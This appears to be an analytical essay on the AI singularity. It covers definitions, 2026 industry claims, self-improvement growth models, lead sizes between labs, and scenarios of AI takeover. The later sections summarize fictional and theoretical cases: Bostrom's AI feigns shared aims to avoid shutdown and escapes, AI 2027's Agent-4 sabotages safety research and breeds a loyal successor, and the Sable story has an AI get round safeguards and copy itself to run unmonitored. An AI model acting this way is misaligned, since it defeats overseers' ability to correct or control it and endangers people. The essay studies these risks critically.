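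People can confidently predict the winner of a chess game only when the gap in skill is large. Kasparov and Deep Blue were fairly close in strength in 1997, so Kasparov was able to win the first game before losing the match. The prediction also relies on both players wanting to win, the rules being fixed, and the two sides starting out equal, none of which can be assumed with AI. A grandmaster may lose on purpose to a six-year-old daughter, or lose to a good club player after starting without a queen and both rooks. Similarly, a superintelligence might not be trying to win control, and humans would start out controlling all the power stations. The chess example therefore shows that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the moves, but not that a superintelligence would take over.

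On Transpolitica, Wood answers the same difficulty in his own definition with the example of a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everyone knows the result will be devastating. The comparison is flawed because people have seen nuclear bombs explode but have never seen what a superintelligence does.

Wood also discusses an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, and its image works better. Maxwell imagined someone on a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible push decides which valley they go down. Nobody can predict which one it will be, even though anyone can map both. One of the valleys may be a world that an AI controls, and such a world might even be quite easy to forecast. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make as many park benches as possible. He thought it was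 hard to see why anyone would build it, but if it took over, we could predict that it would eventually turn as much of the universe as it could into benches.

### The claims of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." The line followed two hours of announcements about search boxes and smart glasses. Hassabis told an interviewer that his team had debated the line, according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. A month later, in a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published, he said that people would realize in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills.

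Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast, and added that he had been waiting for it his whole life. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, had said much the same a few days earlier. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026) introduced the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, by writing that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity.

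None of them can have meant a takeover. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that in the same podcast Altman called other companies' visions of the future terrifying and promised to make sure they did not come about. He would not promise that unless he thought people were still in charge. Clark's lecture was mainly about how humanity could share the benefits of AI through foresight and restraint. That would be odd advice if an AI had already taken control, and it also fits poorly with the lecture's title, since an event horizon is supposed to prevent foresight.

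ABC News described the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself and sets off rapid progress that may be hard to control, which is close to an intelligence explosion. But according to 华尔街见闻, Altman also said that progress was gradual, not explosive, and that scientists had become two to three times as productive. He had written in 2025 that humanity was already past the event horizon. His description sounds most like Kurzweil's idea of a period of very fast change. People can live in such a period for years and discuss it publicly, which would be hard to do during a takeover.

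There is evidence of acceleration. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* summarizes figures that Clark collected in the spring. The tasks that an AI can complete half the time went from those that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, for the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5, to those that would take roughly twelve hours, which is more than ten doublings. On a set of machine-learning competitions that resemble the work of building AI, the top score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 percent. These gains do not prove that AI is causing the rise, since companies also bought far more chips in those years.

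An intelligence explosion would require AI to do most of the work of building better AI. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could soon build itself without human involvement and called for a global pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The word "soon" implies that AI was not yet doing so.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word, then tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not grown beyond human control, since people could still shut AI down and mostly don't out of greed. He added that people have not merged with machines in the way Kurzweil predicted, and that they can still see into the future to some extent. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to beat everyone at everything. Marcus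 had earlier bet on a list of ten things that such an AI should be able to do, and by his count existing AI had managed no more than two.

Marcus is right about Good's definition, and right that the executives should say what they mean. But his count is from the summer, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it may be out of date. His point about shutting AI down is also weaker than it looks, because people who could do it in principle might not agree to do it, and he concedes that greed gets in the way. He is right that "foothills" is the safer word, but mainly because a foothill can be any distance from a mountain.

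Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave a different reply in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take the singularity to require a machine that improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and they deny that today's AI does either. A model's internal settings are fixed before anyone uses it. The OpenAI model that had broken into another company's systems that month was unchanged by the experience. To make a smarter model, people have to start a new training run.

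The frozen settings matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's machine only had to design a better machine, not alter itself, much as parents can have cleverer children without changing their own brains. Their stronger point is that people still start and steer the process. They also object that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to any claim that AI has "passed" humans in general, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because an AI could be better than people at nearly every task without anyone combining the results into one score.

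Vinge's 1998 replies list symptoms that offer another way to check the claims. If engineers went on building large systems by ordinary software engineering, he would bet against a singularity. If, in ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms, a singularity was probably on its way. By Wood's account, neural networks, which developers train rather than program, had their breakthrough around 2012, within the period Vinge gave. Another symptom was lasting unemployment caused by technology rather than by jobs moving elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. ABC News reports thousands of job cuts that companies attributed to AI, while Marcus points to employers who boasted of replacing staff and then quietly hired people again.

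The table compares the main definitions with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What would have to be true | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology advances faster and faster | Arguably yes |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology helps to build better technology | Yes, but for centuries already |
| Event horizon, mild form | Progress is harder to understand than past progress | Arguably yes, in some fields |
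| Event horizon, strong form | Nobody can predict anything that follows | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | An AI greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains | No |
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI and soon leaves the human level far behind | No, though parts of the loop exist |
| Merger with machines | People become much smarter by joining with AI | No |
| First-AI takeover | The first superintelligent AI gains lasting control of the world | No |

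The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the mild event horizon, because someone who read a line every second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. AI meets only the least dramatic definitions of the singularity. One of these, self-improving technology, also fits the Victorian era, when steam engines powered the workshops that made parts for better steam engines.

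### Is takeover a good definition?

The best argument for the takeover definition is that it names an event that would matter to everybody. Faster growth can be good or bad, and people have always had trouble predicting the future, but losing control of the world to an AI would change every other question about politics and survival. It would also be permanent, so people would have to think about it beforehand. The definition also sets a condition that can clearly go unmet. Altman can say that the world is in the singularity, and it is hard to name anything that would prove him wrong, but if he said that an AI had taken control, journalists could test the claim by asking which one.

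However, building a disputed outcome into the definition can hide real disagreements. Suppose two people bet on whether the singularity will happen by 2040. One expects an obedient superintelligence in 2035, and the other thinks nobody will ever build one. Under the takeover definition, both would bet against the singularity, despite disagreeing about whether superintelligence is coming. The definition also leaves no name for the good outcomes. Wood quotes the science fiction writer David Brin, who described a "positive singularity" in which ordinary people improve themselves enormously and nobody forces them to do anything. If a singularity is a takeover by an AI, that phrase is close to a contradiction.

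A takeover might also be hard to recognize until it was too late. An astronaut who falls into a very large black hole feels nothing special on crossing the event horizon, and would learn that there is no way out only by trying to turn back. People who depended on an AI might likewise not discover that they had lost control until they first tried to overrule it. Vinge allowed for this in his message to the mailing list, which included the possibility that the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable". He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought one gentle version, in which people and their technology grow into a single organism, had happened centuries ago.

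A takeover would be hard to recognize whatever people called it, but the other objections disappear if they call it a takeover rather than the singularity. They could then say that a superintelligence had arrived and still argue about whether it would take control.

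## Would the first superintelligent AI be far enough ahead of the rest?

The first superintelligent AI could take over the world only if it were far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, a lead Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. If a competitor had a second one within days, the first would have little chance, because people could use the second to resist it. The size of the lead would depend on how quickly the leader improved and how quickly its discoveries reached other people. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both in their 2008 blog debate and again in person in 2011, without agreeing.

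### Hanson and Yudkowsky on pulling away

The posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), begin with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.) UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for making one another, as a better lathe might make a better drill, which then makes a better lathe. It plans to spend millions repeating this cycle. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors and to consider what would persuade them that this plan had even a tiny chance.

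Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and later led a team that did so. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Few people have been so far ahead in such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

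Hanson listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technology race finishes. The winner's margin is larger when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It is smaller when competitors buy parts from one another, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. It also shrinks when information leaks, because the losers can copy the winner. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over the course of history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas the gains from farming and industry were shared much more evenly.

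Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes something it can use to produce more. Engelbart's team had little of this, because a mouse helps a programmer edit text but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky argued that humans had produced nearly all of civilization without being able to redesign their brains. An AI could improve its own mind, and each gain would make it better at finding the next. He also argued that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects, using humans and chimpanzees as an example. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have been to the moon.

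The leader might also gain an advantage by controlling computers. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them, whereas many people can use a good design at once.

So far, events have favoured Hanson's view. Modern AI came from thousands of researchers who read each other's papers and changed jobs often, and several companies have stayed close together at the front. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, and that approach lost to one general method, training large neural networks. AI may therefore depend on a few big ideas more than he expected. People also did nearly all the research for most of this time. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does the research, so the record of human researchers can't settle it.

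### When growth speeds itself up

AI that helps with research will speed it up at first. Research will keep accelerating only if AI's ability to find ideas improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that AIs do all of a company's research, and that doubling their capability doubles how much they get done in a month. The first doubling takes a year. The AIs then work twice as fast, but they have used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling requires more work. If each doubling requires exactly twice as much work as the last, each one takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

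If the second doubling requires only 1.4 times as much work as the first, it takes eight and a half months. The third takes six months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. If the second doubling requires four times as much work, it takes two years and the third takes four. In this case, AI is still improving itself, but more and more slowly.

Economists' growth models express this with a single number. Let r be the number of times capability doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and the AIs doing the work are twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

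2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1, so growth speeds up only if each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of capability. In the examples, r is 1 for the steady company, 2 for the accelerating one, and 1/2 for the slowing one.

In the debate, Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Crossing the threshold would probably have a less dramatic effect on AI research. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 6 percent less time than the one before, so a company whose first doubling takes a year still needs nearly seven months for its tenth. A takeoff that lasts weeks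 would need an r well above 1, or AI that was already improving very fast when it took over the research.

### How three months could become a large lead

Suppose the second-best company follows the same path as the leader but reaches each point three months later. The gap in time never changes, but the gap in capability depends on how much the leader improves in those three months. If the lead is L months and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower.

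| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Week | 20 times | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

With six-month doublings, a three-month lead can win customers. If doublings take one week, the same lead contains 13 of them, a factor of 8,192. This is the best argument that the first superintelligence could leave everyone behind even if the race had been close until then. A company would only have to enter the fast phase first, without having made a secret breakthrough years ahead of the others.

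The leader needs the full three months to build up this advantage, and its software may hit a ceiling before then. Suppose the best possible software is 100 times as good as the software at the start of the fast phase. With one-week doublings, the leader reaches that ceiling in just under seven weeks. It then has a hundredfold advantage for about six weeks, until the follower enters the fast phase in week 13. The advantage shrinks from then on and is gone when the follower reaches the same ceiling in week 20. If the ceiling is much higher, the ratio between the two stops growing once the follower enters the fast phase, because both then double at the same rate.

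An 8,000-fold advantage in research ability wouldn't extend to everything, because the leader would have few, if any, more chips, buildings or employees than it had three months earlier.

### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence but sees no good reason to expect it to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than us soon afterwards. Very rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

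Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish in shallow water are easy to fool and get caught first, leaving the deeper, shrewder ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, the number of transistors kept doubling on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to put in far more money and people. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

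He is right that ideas get harder to find, but r already includes this effect, and his chip example meets the growth condition. Transistor counts doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times in those 43 years. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while progress stayed steady, effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistors. If AI software followed the same pattern and AIs did all the research, growth would accelerate sharply.

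But a transistor count doesn't measure intelligence. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anybody would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess and Go results are less discouraging than they look, because a rating that rises in a straight line means the odds of winning grow exponentially, but the weather results are harder to discount.

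Chalmers supports the claim that better designers make proportionately better systems by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He accepts that r may have been high at some moments, but he denies that anyone has shown it would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

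Bottlenecks could also keep the first superintelligent AI from getting far ahead. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Training a model, building a power station and waiting for customer feedback all take time, and any one of these could be the part that AI can't speed up.

These objections are strong against the claim that growth would never end, but weaker against the claim that one AI could gain a large lead, because that needs only a short burst of growth. Suppose bottlenecks limit the speed-up to ten times today's pace. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If capability now doubles every four months, the leader would be about 180 times as capable as its nearest rival. A takeover may not require an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, which is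 the bar Thorstad sets.

### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to settle some questions by experiment. To find out whether a new training method works, they have to train a model with it. A company whose AIs suddenly did the work of a million scientists would still have the same number of chips, so most of the scientists would spend their time waiting to use them. But better researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn more from small ones. More efficient software also helps, because a method that halves the computation a training run needs lets the same chips do twice as many runs.

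In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organization Forethought distinguish an explosion in software alone, one in software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that includes the whole supply chain. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it could happen inside data centres that the leader already has. A full-stack explosion would spread power across many countries and industries. Hanson's point about suppliers applies here too. If the leader needs a factory in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, it has to share some of its gains with those suppliers, and both governments will notice how much it is ordering.

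Davidson and colleagues estimate that these feedback loops could increase effective compute (computing power plus the gains from using it better) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Limits that high would leave room for an enormous lead, though people have little experience forecasting over such a large range.

A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has a more modest central estimate. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. One of its authors later admitted that the estimate of software's limits was especially speculative. He had interviewed people about how much more efficient AI could become than the brain, asked others to review their guesses, and used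 a range that he agreed was probably too narrow. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates how many human researchers it would take to match the AIs' contribution, which avoids having to measure intelligence. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI work each unit of it could do was growing about tenfold. Total AI research effort could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. At that rate, AI research effort would grow from one hundredth of the human effort to match it in about 17 months, and reach a hundred times the human effort in another 17.

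These figures are for all the AI in the world. If five companies shared the growth equally, the world would change very quickly, but none of them would have a lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects the biggest training runs to grow only about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electricity and other resources. Combined with better algorithms, that might give a ten-million-fold gain over a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is slower than the recent rate of at least tenfold a year.

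### Leaks, copying and theft

A follower can shrink the lead by taking shortcuts. The easiest is learning that something is possible. When one company shows that a method works, its competitors can stop trying the alternatives, and a researcher who changes jobs can tell them which details matter. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, for little more than the price of a subscription. A spy might steal the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers. A thief with enough chips to run it could make up years of work overnight.

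All of this makes a long lead unlikely while progress is slow. But if AI capability doubled every week, a model stolen a month earlier would be about one-twentieth as capable as the leader's current one. Thieves would have to steal repeatedly, and they could keep up only if they also entered the fast phase.

The leader could also become harder to copy. It can prevent competitors from distilling its best model by not selling access to it. If AIs do most of the research, fewer people know how the newest model works, and an AI can't leave for a better-paid job at a competitor. Automated research could therefore reverse the trend towards leakier information that Hanson relied on, at least inside one company. But many copies of an AI could also leak a secret to many places if somebody persuaded or tricked them.

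### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on this question. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers took the growing use of AI at AI companies as a sign that full automation was coming. Others considered it a mundane extension of the software tools programmers already had.

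The best evidence for a real speed-up comes from a study of research at Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. A few days later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was speeding up one lab's research.

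Doubling the rate of progress is a large effect, but it doesn't produce an insurmountable lead. If doublings used to take six months and now take three, a three-month lead goes from a 1.4-fold advantage to a twofold one. The effect would matter much more if the speed-up kept growing, and one estimate of the current rate can't show whether it will. At the upper end of METR's range, Anthropic would be progressing three times as fast as before, and at the lower end the change would be hard to distinguish from the effect of buying more chips.

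Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the research but humans remain involved. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute.

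Then, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements can both be true. If AI makes debugging ten times faster and debugging is a fifth of the work, the project finishes about 18 percent sooner, and someone in charge of release dates might well call that a major factor. The company's view may also have changed within a few weeks, or people may be more cautious in safety reports than in interviews.

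In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to Good's original idea. They asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time but achieved at most 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

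One technique is a small sample, and a model that fails this test may still save its makers a lot of time. Together, the results suggest that AI is now very useful for the engineering in AI research and much less useful for original ideas. The growth condition assumes that AIs do all the research. As long as people supply the ideas, that part of the work won't get twice as fast when the AIs do.

### How far apart are the developers?

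The leading developers are close together, though the size of the gap depends partly on how it is measured. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI found the two models roughly level on its index of benchmarks, but when it graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Astra scored 17 points lower.

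The ranking of AI labs can also change quickly. In August 2026 the industry analysts SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By the end of November, Sina had published *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), or "Why is Gemini suddenly good again?" If Google could return to contention in about three months, it was probably never very far behind.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity,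 which is more relevant to a takeover than most academic subjects.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2022, according to figures that Clark collected. At that pace, an AI with a three-month lead could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its competitors could, and one with a seven-month lead could complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. If the first superintelligence appeared tomorrow with such a lead and AI kept improving at this pace, several competitors would have their own before the end of next year.

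These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Suppose that company A finishes a model in January and sells it from June, while company B finishes an equally good one in April and sells it from May. Customers will think B is a month ahead, but A is actually three months ahead. Comparisons between open and closed models have the same problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be three months behind the best product and much further behind the best model in existence, although Moonshot may have a better unreleased model too.

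The error would be largest in the fast phase, when it mattered most, because a company would then have good reasons to keep its newest model private. It can't use the same chips for research while they serve customers, and the answers it sells can help a rival train a copy. Hanson's UberTool planned similar secrecy. A company can let outside testers look inside, as Anthropic did with METR, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted some of their findings. Competitors without that access could watch for a company that bought more and more chips while its products improved no faster, but this could mean either that the company was three months ahead or that it was wasting its money.

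## Could a lead in intelligence be turned into control of the world?

An AI far more capable than every person and every other AI would still be software on computers that somebody else owns, with no army, factories or hands. To take over the world, it would have to turn its intelligence into power. People are far more intelligent than bacteria but have never managed to control them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar objection in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence among people to a person among mice. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the book, Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant among mice. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but almost no control over what mice do.

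One member of the reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power, because most of that power comes from knowledge that later generations accumulated. An AI, however, would start with nearly everything people have written down. It would still need tools, and time to build them without anyone stopping it.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom describes how an AI might get that time. In the first phase of his scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. In the second, it does most of this work alone, and an intelligence explosion makes it superintelligent. It then secretly forms a long-term plan, pretends to share its makers' aims so that they don't shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. In the last phase, it is strong enough to act openly and may begin by killing the people who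 could oppose it.

Nick Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls a skill a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. An AI that could outwit any single security engineer would not necessarily have a hacking superpower, because it would face all of them at once, along with their software. But the AI would not need all six skills at the start. If it were very good at AI research, it could give itself better social skills, and if it were very good at making money, it could pay people to do what it couldn't.

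In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to get its way at least "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures set up beforehand. He also thinks that a patient agent with no opponents and no more than human intelligence could eventually colonize much of the universe. So even on his account, the difficult part is getting rid of the opponents, and the AI prepares for that in the secret phase. If people could read its plans during those weeks or months, the takeover would fail at that stage.

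### Two later stories

Later writers described the steps in more detail. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the company nearly finds out. When testers add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, almost as if it had been using part of its mind to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks the safety team's memo to a newspaper, and a committee of company managers and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the AI because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

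Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 soon advises most senior officials. At the end of 2027 it could attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". The United States and China fear each other, so each lets its AIs build weapons and robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace under which one new AI replaces them both. The new AI serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both nations. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

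The takeover in AI 2027 depends most on people handing over authority. The AI never defeats an army, because the armies have put it in charge. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the story doesn't rely on superhuman persuasion. It does rely on a committee vote. If two of the six members who voted to keep using Agent-4 had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have put it aside. In a second ending OpenBrain does so, and people keep control, although only a few of them have much say. The AI that takes over in the first ending is a later design that carries on the goals of the first superintelligences, so a strict reader of the takeover definition might not count it.

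Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a faster story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the plot. An AI called Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs the copy unmonitored. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after that, then invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

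Sable's takeover depends almost entirely on having a copy that nobody is watching, because as long as it runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can read its output and switch it off. Kraus finds it hard to believe that nobody would notice. In the story, the company does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Sable can also solve the Riemann hypothesis. When Claude did that in November 2026, outside testers were already studying its maker, and the maker had called for a global pause. People were paying more attention than they do in the story, although attention alone isn't enough to secure a laboratory.

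On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* partly accepts that more time could make a takeover harder. It says governments could require laboratories to check that they aren't making dangerous DNA, and a huge effort could make the internet much harder for an AI to hide in. But it adds that extra time helps only if people use it.

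Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would certainly win, but it would arrive with its tanks already built. A newly trained AI would be more like a modern general sent back to 1825 alone, who would know a great deal about tanks but would have to persuade people to mine the ore needed to build them.

### Numbers and speed instead of genius

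Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of merely human ability could take over the world if there were enough of them. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would worry about them even if none were smarter than us. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason, since they could quickly come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

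The figures in *AI 2027* show how such a population might arise. If 300,000 copies each think fifty times as fast as a person, they do as much thinking as 15 million people. They also don't sleep, and a company can make as many copies of its best worker as its chips can run. But the copies speed up OpenBrain's research only about fifty times, because experiments still need chips.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require a mysterious superhuman plan, so it is more persuasive than the Sable story to anyone who doubts that microscopic factories are possible. However, his AIs need millions of chips and someone to pay for the electricity. A population that large could hide inside a company that had deliberately put it to work, but hardly on a few stolen servers. The copies would also have to act together. If they didn't share goals, some of them might report the others.

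In the 2019 essay *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Kokotajlo argued that someone could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI improved over years rather than days, which many people had thought impossible. A lead of ordinary length could be enough if technology was advancing much faster than usual. An air force from 1944 would have had little chance against one from 1974. If AI made all technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give a country or company the same thirty-year advantage.

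Today's leads are much shorter than three years. With the two-month lead in *AI 2027* and research at fifty times the normal pace, the leader would be about eight years ahead, and only in AI software. The leader would also have to turn better designs into equipment. The air force of 1974 had thirty years' worth of new aircraft and trained pilots as well as better designs. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, considers a decisive advantage less likely in a slow takeoff because several projects would be taking off at the same time. Kokotajlo's argument shows that a slow takeoff doesn't rule out domination, but technology would have to advance extraordinarily fast, in factories as well as in data centres.

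### How a head start becomes a richer country

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this question is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from RAND, an American research organization that often works for the government. It models two rival economies, one of which gets advanced AI first. Past technological leads have always faded. A shorter article on the same research, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples. Sytsma asks what would have to be different for a lead in AI to keep growing.

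In the simplest version there are two gaps between the leader and the follower. T is the gap in the quality of their AI, and D is the gap in how widely they use it. Once the head start itself is over, the gaps change like this:

dT/dt = pT + bD

dD/dt = cT + qD

If p is negative, the follower catches up by copying. If p is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls away. The number q is always negative because the leader eventually runs out of new places to use AI. b measures how much a country learns from using its AI, and c measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. Both gaps close only if p + q < 0 and pq > bc.

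Suppose p and q are both −0.2, so pq is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.9, bc is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its AI isn't improving itself. The leader learns from its customers faster than the follower can copy it.

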